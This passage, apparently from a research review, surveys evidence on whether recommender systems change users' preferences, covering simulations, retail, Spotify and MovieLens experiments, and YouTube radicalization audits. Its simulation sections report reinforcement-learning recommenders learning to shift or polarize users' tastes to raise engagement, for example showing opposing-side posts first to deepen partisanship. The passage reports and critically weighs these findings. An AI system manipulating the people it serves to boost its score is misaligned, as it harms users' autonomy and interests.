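| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training. It did so by moving users away from their original tastes and gathering them in one region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though not as far, even though its training did not reward this.

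### Which changes are safe?

The penalized recommenders in the table use Carroll and colleagues' proposed solution. They name "safe shifts" in taste that they somewhat trust, rather than trying to define harmful ones. They then penalize a recommender if the items users pick would be worth less to people whose tastes had followed those shifts. One safe shift is no change. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call "natural".

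In training, this means adding the three values in the table with equal weight. An item worth 0.9 by a user's current taste, −0.5 by their initial taste and −0.1 by their "natural" taste scores 0.3. An item worth 0.6 by all three scores 1.8, so the recommender learns to choose it over the first.

The penalty raised the value of the long-horizon recommender's items, as judged by users' initial tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. The rise in value shows that the penalty worked as designed, but not that users were better off, because value by initial tastes was part of what the recommender was maximizing.

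Treating a random recommender as natural is harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how tastes would develop if people could survey everything on offer and choose freely, and they use random lists as a practical substitute. But random lists have effects of their own. In this simulation, they led users to drift the other way round the circle, towards the region near 80°. On a real service, they would mostly show people whatever kind of item was most common in the catalogue.

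Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the penalty ignores what people want their tastes to become. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that got him to like them would help him, but a penalty for departing from initial tastes would treat the change as harm. They suggest that services learn which changes users would welcome and ask before causing them. They admit that a recommender could still influence people's wishes about their own tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes and consider it a cautious starting point.

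They also want companies to forecast such changes before releasing a recommender. To test whether this is feasible, they trained a model on the lists simulated users saw and the choices they made, without access to their tastes. It predicted those tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. But it overestimated the value of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's items, judged by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes produce choices, and nobody can check that assumption against users' actual tastes on a real service.

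### Polarizing users first and satisfying them later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a political version of the problem. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They define a system as exploiting tampering when it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

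Their recommender sends each user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It tracks only how many posts it has sent from each source and how many the user has clicked. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Whenever partisan users see a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, which does not apply to centrists, on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

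Tampering could earn the recommender more clicks. If the strongly left-wing user's tastes stayed fixed, 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose the recommender instead begins with ten right-wing posts, and each multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.065 (an invented figure). Those ten posts earn one click and bring the chance to 75%. The remaining 20 posts, all left-wing, earn 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

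The recommender, trained by Q-learning, found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it mostly sent centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the run, which helped it identify the type of user. It then sent mainly right-wing posts until about halfway through, and mainly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of partisan user that were not in the training.

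A much cruder program than Q-learning got about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because Q-learning repeatedly learned the polarizing strategy even though a far less manipulative one worked about as well. But the similar results also suggest that tampering gained little, even in a simulation built to allow it. A small drawback, such as a few users leaving in irritation, might have outweighed the gain.

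In the simulation, a recommender can also gain clicks while making a user harder to predict, although Russell's argument links more clicks to greater predictability. A moderately left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing post. Even a forecaster who knew that chance exactly would have an expected log loss of 0.611. If tampering raises the chance to 50%, the recommender gains clicks, but the loss rises to 0.693. The user becomes more predictable than at the start only once the chance passes 70%, and at 75% the loss is 0.562.

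### What the researchers built in

In all three simulations, the researchers created users who could change and a score that improved when those users changed. Krueger and colleagues say that their readers change "by construction", and that their experiment tests only whether the training method makes this happen faster or further. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and note that not every real setting will be like this. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarization as greatly simplified.

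The simulations show that common training methods can find and use such an effect when it exists, without anyone telling the system to look for it. This is informative because a recommender could have failed to learn the strategy even in these small worlds, but it doesn't show how often the conditions hold on actual services. Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) extends the work on tampering to recommenders deliberately designed to shift political beliefs. He says his simulation is not meant to prove that this is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

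The simulated users also either cannot leave or are replaced when they do. Carroll and colleagues' users must pick something from every list. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users stay for all 30 posts, including seven or eight in a row that they mostly dislike. A real reader might close the app, and the recommender would lose the later clicks that were supposed to make up for those posts. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, readers can leave, but somebody always arrives at the next step, so losing readers never reduces traffic. A company that depends on advertising would have a strong reason to keep its unpredictable readers.

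Users may also resist changes to their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who consume less when their opinions drift, which can limit the drift. The platform profits from consumption, so it does better when users are passive. It is unclear whether real people notice such changes soon enough to react.

### Looking for changed preferences in real records

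Nobody had measured such influence on real services when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022. Researchers have since looked for changing preferences in those services' records, but they have found it difficult to separate the recommender's influence from everything else that changes people's preferences.

Part of the problem is that services don't always keep the data needed to measure changes in taste. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an internal audit of a mobile news app, covered the first half of 2026 and 1,583 user profiles. Even with access to the raw logs, the auditors had only each user's current preference profile and no full history of how the user had revised it, so they could not compare people's stated interests before and after months of recommendations. The recommendation logs also left out some of what users could have seen elsewhere in the app.

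Purchase and review histories go back further and show plenty of change. *MEMOIR* (2026) finds that shifting preferences are the norm among Amazon reviewers. Its measure combines changes in the mix of product categories, changes in average ratings and the share of products that are new to the user. However, people who rarely review the same product twice will score high on novelty even if their tastes stay the same, and new parents start buying nappies whether or not a recommender suggests them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) uses interaction data to learn how users' preferences move, for instance between genres of books. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the method learns a causal graph of the factors that influence those preferences. But a record of someone moving from novels to textbooks does not by itself show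 whether recommendations caused the move.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of the Chinese retail sites Jingdong and Taobao. The study compared shoppers with accounts, who got personalized recommendations, to shoppers without accounts, who got generic ones. Personalized recommendations reinforced individual preferences, and shoppers became worse at picking the products that experts considered best. But people who open accounts may differ from those who don't, and what they choose from a personalized list doesn't show what they would want from a different one.

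Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested the idea behind Russell's claim more directly. If predictable customers are more profitable, Amazon's recommender should have made it harder over the years for customers to change their tastes. Rystrøm applied a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to book ratings from 1998 to 2018. In each period, a user gets a score for each category, such as thrillers, which is the sum of their star ratings weighted by how well each book fits the category. A user has changed preferences when this score rises above their usual range and later falls below it, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. A user whose scores in between are 5, 4 and 3 has a barrier of 12, three times that of a user who makes the same change with a single score of 4 in between.

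Of roughly 15 million users, 50,626 had changed preferences by this definition. Their barriers grew over the two decades, after adjustment for how many ratings they had given. The trend was highly statistically significant, but even a tiny trend would be in a dataset this large. The sample also excludes everyone whose tastes never changed enough to register, including the people a coercive recommender would have trapped most completely. The measure adds up stars, so more generous ratings could also raise it.

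Rystrøm acknowledges that the sample is biased and that the measure may not capture how hard it is to change preferences. A more basic limitation is that the data contain ratings but no recommendations, and no comparable group of customers who bought books without a recommender. The trend fits Russell's argument, but a growing catalogue or a change in who writes reviews might also have produced it.

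## Field experiments in shops, music and film services

Suppose Ana buys two jazz albums, Ben buys two rock albums and Carla buys two folk albums. Their shop then starts recommending albums, and all three buy the same jazz album and the same rock album instead. Each now buys from two genres rather than one, so individual diversity has risen. But the shop sells two different albums instead of six, so aggregate diversity has fallen.

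In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show that recommenders can have this double effect. A recommender that learns from past sales tends to lead customers to products that are new to them but already popular with others. In later simulations, including the 2018 homogenization study, users' choices also converged. Experiments with real customers have found the double effect in one shop and nearly the reverse on Spotify.

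### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. It covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. The retailer assigned visitors to groups at random. About 77% saw no recommendations, and the rest saw a panel of other products, usually six, on each product page they opened. For some visitors, the panel showed items that people who bought the product had also bought. For the rest, it showed items that people who viewed the product had also viewed. Both are forms of collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in customers' behaviour and needs no information about the products.

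Both panels concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product, and the purchase-based panel had the stronger effect. Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient across narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. In the home and pets department, the purchase-based panel raised the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80, while in clothing it stayed at 0.74. The increase was statistically significant in seven of the sixteen departments with the purchase-based panel and in four with the view-based panel. Concentration across individual products, rather than subcategories, rose in all sixteen departments with both panels.

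They found no consistent change in how varied each person's purchases were, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of those bought a single item. The measure was also insensitive because the site had 963 subcategories. A customer who bought from just one would have a Gini coefficient of 0.9990, and one who split purchases equally between two would have 0.9979. The few significant results within departments were mixed. With the purchase-based panel, for example, individual grocery shopping became more varied and toy shopping less so.

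Lee and Hosanagar linked two subcategories whenever a customer bought from both. Without recommendations, the five best-selling subcategories were linked to an average of 36 others and made up 10.0% of sales. With the purchase-based panel, they were linked to an average of 52 and made up 14.5% of sales. Customers were combining more kinds of product, as Ana, Ben and Carla did, but they tended to add the same kinds.

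Less popular products lost market share without losing sales. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 5% more items than buyers who saw no recommendations, and visitors who saw the view-based panel looked at 11% more items. Under both panels, the least popular quarter of subcategories sold more than it would have without recommendations, but popular subcategories gained more. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 10 out of 1,000 to 11 out of 1,200 (invented figures), its share falls from 1% to 0.92%.

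A feedback loop probably contributed little to these results. The retailer retrained its recommenders every three days, which allows only four or five rounds in two weeks. It trained them on behaviour across the whole site, where most visitors saw no recommendations. Sales therefore seem to have become more concentrated without the many rounds of retraining that drive convergence in simulations.

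### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which personalization narrowed each listener's choices and made listeners less alike. For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify placed a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Users in the control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country. For each user in the treatment group, a neural network chose ten podcasts, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The row disappeared once someone had played or followed any podcast, so it mostly influenced which podcast people tried first.

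Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 29%. Nearly all the gain came from new listeners, as the number of people who played at least one podcast rose by 36%. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

They measured individual diversity by the entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and sport:

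H = −Σ *s* ln *s*,

where *s* is the share of listening in each category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations.

The listeners in that comparison aren't strictly alike, because personalization drew in people who would otherwise have ignored podcasts. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found that personalization lowered their entropy by 0.07. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and the newcomers.

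Listeners also became less like one another. Holtz and colleagues compared each person's mix of categories with the average mix in their group, and the difference, by the measure they used, was 6% higher with personalized recommendations. Streams were also spread more evenly across podcasts. Among the 1,000 most popular, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

Entropy extends the measure of unpredictability for clicks from two outcomes to many, so the category of a listener's next podcast is easier to predict from their habits if their entropy is lower. But some of the fall in entropy may have come from how podcasts are labelled. A show can have several category tags, and the researchers split each stream equally among them. Someone who plays only *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, has an entropy of 1.39, twice that of someone who alternates between a comedy show and a sports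 show with one tag each. People who tried podcasts because of personalization played about one and a half each on average, so the number of tags per show could greatly affect their entropy. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall came from people playing shows with fewer tags.

The recommendations also affected listening outside the home screen, where both groups had the same options. Users in the treatment group played 10% more podcasts from places such as search and their own libraries. Entropy was 3% lower among those who listened this way. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations might therefore affect people's preferences. But someone who discovers a podcast on the home screen can return to it through their library without any change in taste.

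Holtz and colleagues followed the users until mid-July, after the difference in recommendations had ended, which is a better test of whether their tastes had changed. The effects on the amount and variety of listening, both on the home screen and elsewhere, quickly shrank, and some disappeared. If two weeks of personalization had given people narrower tastes, some of the narrowing should have lasted.

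The first few weeks of this follow-up are the most informative, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May, in a less prominent position. Spotify also showed podcasts in general less often on the home screen after the experiment, which made any lasting difference harder to detect. The follow-up is therefore good evidence against a large, lasting effect from a brief change to one row of recommendations, but much weaker evidence about people who use a recommender every day for years.

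Holtz and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website. Personalization made individuals' reading less diverse there too, and the effect spread to parts of the site that were not personalized.

### Why people follow recommendations

A recommendation can change what someone chooses by bringing an item to their attention or by telling them they would probably like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get film suggestions. The site doesn't show films or sell anything, so it has no commercial reason to favour particular titles.

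The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They divided the list into consecutive groups of three and randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure set and one to a recommendation set. The site didn't promote films in the control set. It showed some films from the exposure set in surveys, with only a title and poster, and asked users how they expected to rate them. Films in the recommendation set could appear in these surveys and among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page, along with a predicted rating.

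The most informative comparison covers the groups of three in which the site showed at least one film. Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Being in the exposure set raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and being in the recommendation set raised it by another 1.8, to 3.2%. These figures count a film only if there was evidence that the user watched it during the experiment. When the researchers counted every new rating instead, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. The surveys may have prompted people to rate films they had seen years before, which would explain the larger effect of exposure on this measure. On both measures, recommendation had an effect beyond making people aware of a film.

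Recommendations also led users to look for more information about films. They raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect. Recommendations had little direct effect on beliefs. On average, they did not make people more certain about how much they would like a film, and they reduced uncertainty among the least certain users by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers could not measure changes in expectations among people who had already watched the film. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

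These results suggest that recommendations change people's choices partly by informing them, which can happen without any change in their preferences. The experiment cannot show whether users' viewing became more varied or more alike, because it randomized films instead of people. Every user had films in all three sets, so there was no comparison group without recommendations. But the experiment gives some support to the assumption behind *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* that trying one item teaches people about similar ones. After users watched a film, they tended to become more certain about others like it, while recommendations alone had no such effect.

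### Users who choose their own recommendations

Several studies compare people who use recommendations heavily with people who don't, or compare the same people's recommended and unrecommended choices. They cover longer periods than most experiments, but users decide how much to rely on the recommender.

In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) followed users of MovieLens, a film service run by the research lab GroupLens. They used tags to measure how similar films were in content. On a later version of this measure, the films closest to *John Wick* are two of its sequels and *The Equalizer*. The recommender offered users a slightly narrower range of films over time. But among people who watched the recommended films, the range of films watched narrowed less than it did among other users, and they gave higher ratings.

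That title makes a causal claim, but the people who took recommendations may have been more adventurous to begin with. Suppose that 100 curious viewers would each watch eight genres a year without recommendations, 100 settled viewers would each watch four, and following recommendations reduces anyone's total by one. If 80 of the curious viewers and 20 of the settled ones follow recommendations, the followers average 6.2 genres and the others 4.8. Recommendations would appear to broaden viewing even though they narrow it for everyone who follows them.

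Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing the groups at the beginning and end of their rating histories, as GroupLens explains. This helps if curious viewers watch a wider range of films than other viewers by a constant amount, but not if their interests also narrow more slowly over time, whatever the site recommends.

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues found the opposite association. They studied the listening of over 100 million users in July 2019, focusing on paying subscribers. They used about 850 million playlists to represent each song as a list of 40 numbers, with similar lists for songs that often appear together. A user's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening, so a lower score means more varied listening. Someone who plays two songs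 with identical lists scores 1, and someone who plays two unrelated songs equally often scores 0.71.

Nearly all users chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted away from Spotify's selections and towards their own collections. Spotify's selections, which Anderson and colleagues call algorithmic, include radio, charts and playlists compiled by editors as well as personalized playlists.

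Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music themselves when they want to explore. In that case, recommended listening would be narrower even if the recommender had no effect on anyone's overall range. Their randomized experiment makes self-selection more plausible. It found that matching songs closely to past listening mattered much more to people with narrow tastes, who may therefore rely on recommendations more because they get more out of them.

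A user's range was also fairly stable. The correlation between users' scores was 0.72 from one month to the next and 0.56 after a year. After adjustment for how much music people played, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. If variety causes loyalty, a recommender that narrows people's listening could cost the company money. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keen music fans may be more likely both to explore and to pay.

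Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of music streaming, distinguishes four kinds of user and separates algorithmic recommendations from editors' selections. Algorithms and editors could have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, and whether variety rose or fell depended strongly on the kind of user.

*Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes* (Hosanagar, Fleder, Lee and Buja, 2014) examines music purchases and content-based recommendations, which match items by their attributes. According to Lee and Hosanagar, it found that these recommendations increased both aggregate diversity and the overlap between people's purchases. Both can happen if recommendations lead people to buy more. If two people each pick 10 albums at random from 100, on average they will have one in common and own 19 different albums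 between them. If they each pick 20, they will on average share four and own 36 between them. Overlap and variety both rise without anyone steering them towards the same music. But this study also used existing records, and people may be more likely to use a recommender when they already plan to buy more music.

### Why the results point in different directions

The shop and Spotify experiments probably got different results largely because they used different baselines. The shop compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared personalized recommendations with lists of popular podcasts. Those lists gave everyone in a demographic group the same ten suggestions, so almost any personalized system would spread people out more. Suppose 1,000 listeners would choose 300 different podcasts without recommendations, 100 with personalized recommendations and 10 from a popularity list. Personalization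 would then cut variety by two-thirds compared with no recommendations, but increase it tenfold compared with the list. Both findings about aggregate diversity could therefore be correct even if the two recommenders had the same effect.

The algorithms differed as well. The shop's panels depended on what customers had bought or viewed together, which favours products with long sales records. Spotify's network started from each person's taste in music, so it could send two people of the same age and country to different podcasts. The setting also mattered. A shopper saw the panel beside a product they were already considering, and it could lead them to other kinds of product. The podcast row stopped appearing after someone's first choice, so it could not broaden their listening afterwards.

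Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they looked at categories of content, while earlier research usually looked at how concentrated sales were. This may help explain the results for individuals, but it cannot explain those for aggregate diversity, because Holtz and colleagues also found that personalization reduced the concentration of streams.

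*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes two studies in an online music store, in which Matt and colleagues randomly assigned customers to different recommenders or to none. In the first study, collaborative filtering, bestseller lists and random suggestions all increased the diversity of sales, while content-based recommendations did not. In the second, random suggestions increased diversity again, but collaborative filtering reduced it and bestseller lists made no difference.

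## YouTube: audits, viewing records and opinion experiments

The best-known accusation against YouTube is that its recommender pushes people towards extreme beliefs. In a 2018 *New York Times* article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that it keeps offering people more extreme versions of whatever they are watching. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

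People often call such a path a rabbit hole. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish it from a filter bubble, in which recommendations match a viewer's politics but need not become more extreme. The rabbit-hole claim is true only if recommendations become more extreme as people watch, people follow them, and following them changes people's views. Few studies test more than one of these steps.

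The studies also examine different versions of YouTube's recommender. In 2019 YouTube changed it to promote fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules. The company said the change halved the time people spent watching such videos from recommendations. Findings from before and after the change can therefore conflict without either being wrong, and nobody outside YouTube can run the old version again.

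### Audits and comment trails

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for a path to extremism in more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. It compared ordinary media channels with three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them, and the "alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

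The researchers followed the later comments of people who had commented only on the two milder communities. Of the people who fitted this description in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% went on to comment on an alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities.

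A small community can draw many of its members from a large one that few people leave, so the 40% may be less alarming than it sounds beside the 12%. If 5,000 of 100,000 fans of milder channels join an extreme community, bringing it to 12,500 members, 5% of the fans have moved and they make up 40% of the community. The researchers also tracked movement only towards the alt-right, so their figures don't show how many people moved away from it.

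Comments don't reveal how someone found a video, so Ribeiro and colleagues studied recommendations separately. Between May and July 2019, they collected more than two million unpersonalized recommendations and simulated a visitor who clicks through five at random. A visitor who started on an alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With recommended videos, the figure was about 0.05%, even though the simulation excluded the unrelated videos that made up most of the recommendations. The comments are fairly good evidence that some people moved to more extreme channels, but the simulation provides little evidence that recommended videos led them there. Ribeiro and colleagues say their work gives little insight into why people moved.

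Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, disagreed with Tufekci and concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content. They categorised 816 political channels and collected the recommendations YouTube showed each day to an account with no viewing history. These tended to lead away from fringe channels and towards mainstream and partisan news. For example, viewers of conspiracy channels got an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels such as Fox News than viewers of those channels got for conspiracy channels.

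A net flow like this can be misleading when one category is much larger than the other. Suppose mainstream videos carry 10 million recommendations and extreme videos carry 100,000. If 0.5% of the mainstream recommendations point to extreme videos and 60% of the extreme ones point to mainstream videos, 50,000 recommendations lead to extreme videos and 60,000 lead back to mainstream ones. The net flow is towards the mainstream, but the site has still recommended extreme videos to viewers of mainstream videos 50,000 times. Ledwich and Zaitsev's finding that white supremacist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations from any category is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on subtracting one flow from another.

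They also criticized the use of comments to track radicalization, because few viewers comment and those who do may be trying to provoke a reaction. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video, so hostile comments were rare, but commenters may still differ from other viewers. Neither study could test Tufekci's claim properly, because both looked at recommendations made without a viewing history, which a recommender needs to respond to a viewer's growing interest in extreme videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought that logged-in users would get broadly similar recommendations, but they had no data to check this.

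Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave their automated viewers a history. They trained 100,000 of them, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. To place a video on this scale, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many prominent left-wing figures (*L*) and right-wing figures (*R*) those users followed:

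slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*).

If the people who shared a video followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is 0.5. Videos at 0.6 or above count as very right, and those below −0.6 count as very left.

The homepages largely matched the viewers' politics. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right viewers and a very-left video for 58% of very-left viewers. Some recommendations came from the other side, which supports the idea of a leaky filter bubble.

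To look for rabbit holes, Haroon and colleagues had each automated viewer follow YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row. The average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right viewers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left viewers, changes the researchers consider too small to matter. But these averages include only videos from the viewer's own category. For very-right viewers this means videos between 0.6 and 1, so the measure could not detect a shift from moderate videos to extreme ones. The share of videos from the viewer's own category is more informative. It was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start for very-right viewers, and stayed fairly stable for very-left viewers.

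Recommendations for channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic also became more common, rising from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth before declining. About 36% of the automated viewers met at least one such recommendation. Small chances add up over a long trail, so someone who follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2% chance of being problematic, has a 33% chance of meeting at least one that is. The lists of problematic channels were broad. They included white supremacists and QAnon conspiracy theorists, but also socialists and religious conservatives. Ledwich and Zaitsev had placed the commentator Ben Shapiro in the last category.

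*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes another audit, which tested personalized recommendations on YouTube, Reddit and the social network Gab. Only YouTube promoted extreme content. *Systematic review*, which surveys research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, concludes that the recommender can help people find such content. Researchers at New York University had real people log into their own accounts and follow recommendations by a fixed rule for more than 20 steps. Megan Brown, one of the researchers, told the journalist Julia Angwin that they set the threshold for a rabbit hole at the most extreme 5% of content on either side. By that definition, rabbit holes were less common than people had feared. According to Liu and colleagues, recommendations in that study correlated modestly with people's politics but leaned centre-right for everyone.

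### What real viewers watch

All these audits use a rule to decide what to click. Viewing records from real people, who make their own choices, suggest a smaller role for the recommender than the audits do. Ribeiro and others later named this mismatch the "amplification paradox".

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi's group, uses the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos as a session went on, which they should have done if recommendations were leading them step by step to such videos. Their viewing of radical videos didn't increase over the months either. People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit similar sites, and they often reached the videos through links from outside YouTube.

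These records are especially useful because they mostly predate the 2019 change, when YouTube used the recommender that Tufekci criticized. But an average can hide a small number of people who do become more extreme. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a summary of the research, reports that the study observed radicalization in individuals. The records also show only what people clicked on, not what YouTube offered them.

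Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, studied 1,181 American adults who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension logged the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them for a median of 133 days. The researchers used lists of 322 "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable, and 290 "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke.

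A small minority of participants did most of the viewing of both kinds of channel, and a few individuals within that group accounted for much of the total. These viewers tended to have high levels of racial resentment and hostility towards women. Most participants had answered questions about these attitudes in 2018, so their viewing in 2020 can't have caused the answers, though earlier viewing might have. The heavy viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived from links on other sites. Among participants who did not already subscribe to such channels, only 3% watched a video from one because of a recommendation.

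If the 3% rate applied to most of YouTube's roughly 250 million users in the United States, recommendations would have led several million people to these channels within months. But many of them might have been watching Joe Rogan's podcast, which accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Subscriptions are also hard to interpret. Subscribing shows that someone wants a channel's videos, but they may have discovered the channel through a recommendation years before. YouTube then recommends more of the channel's videos because they subscribed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the old recommender might already have radicalized the people most open to such videos, and they call their estimate of how often people fall into rabbit holes a lower bound.

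### Bots that copy real users

Viewing records don't show what the same people would have watched if they had left every choice to the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to find out. Their team included two of the researchers from the 2019 study of comments. The experiment worked as follows:

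1. The researchers took a sequence of 120 videos from a real person's viewing record.
2. Four bots, each logged into a Google account with a cleared history, watched the first 60 videos in order. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
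4. The researchers compared how partisan the bots' last 60 videos were.

Suppose the person's last 60 videos have an average partisan score of 0.20, where positive numbers are right-wing, and the videos the recommender chose average 0.05. The researchers attribute the 0.15 gap to the person's own preferences. If the recommender were pulling people towards extremes, the gap would be negative.

The viewing records came from a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Only about 1.1% of sequences were dominated by far-right videos, so the researchers deliberately oversampled those sequences. They used 125 sequences in the experiment, 93 from far-right viewers and 32 from viewers of mostly centrist content, and repeated most of them two or three times.

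The table gives the baseline gap from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the bots had watched in the first half. The last column divides the gap by 0.08, the standard deviation of the partisan scores.

| How the bot chose | Baseline gap | Confidence interval | Gap in s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
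| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so the recommender led to less partisan videos than people chose for themselves. Each additional far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. For viewers of centrist content, the recommender made little difference. The gap didn't change over the 60 steps, so there was no sign that the recommender gradually led the bots to more extreme videos. An additional experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

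The earlier study of viewing records had found that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan content. After such a burst, real people's later videos were more partisan than those of the bots, although the bots had watched the same burst. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst is a sign of a change in what the person wants and does not trigger more extreme recommendations.

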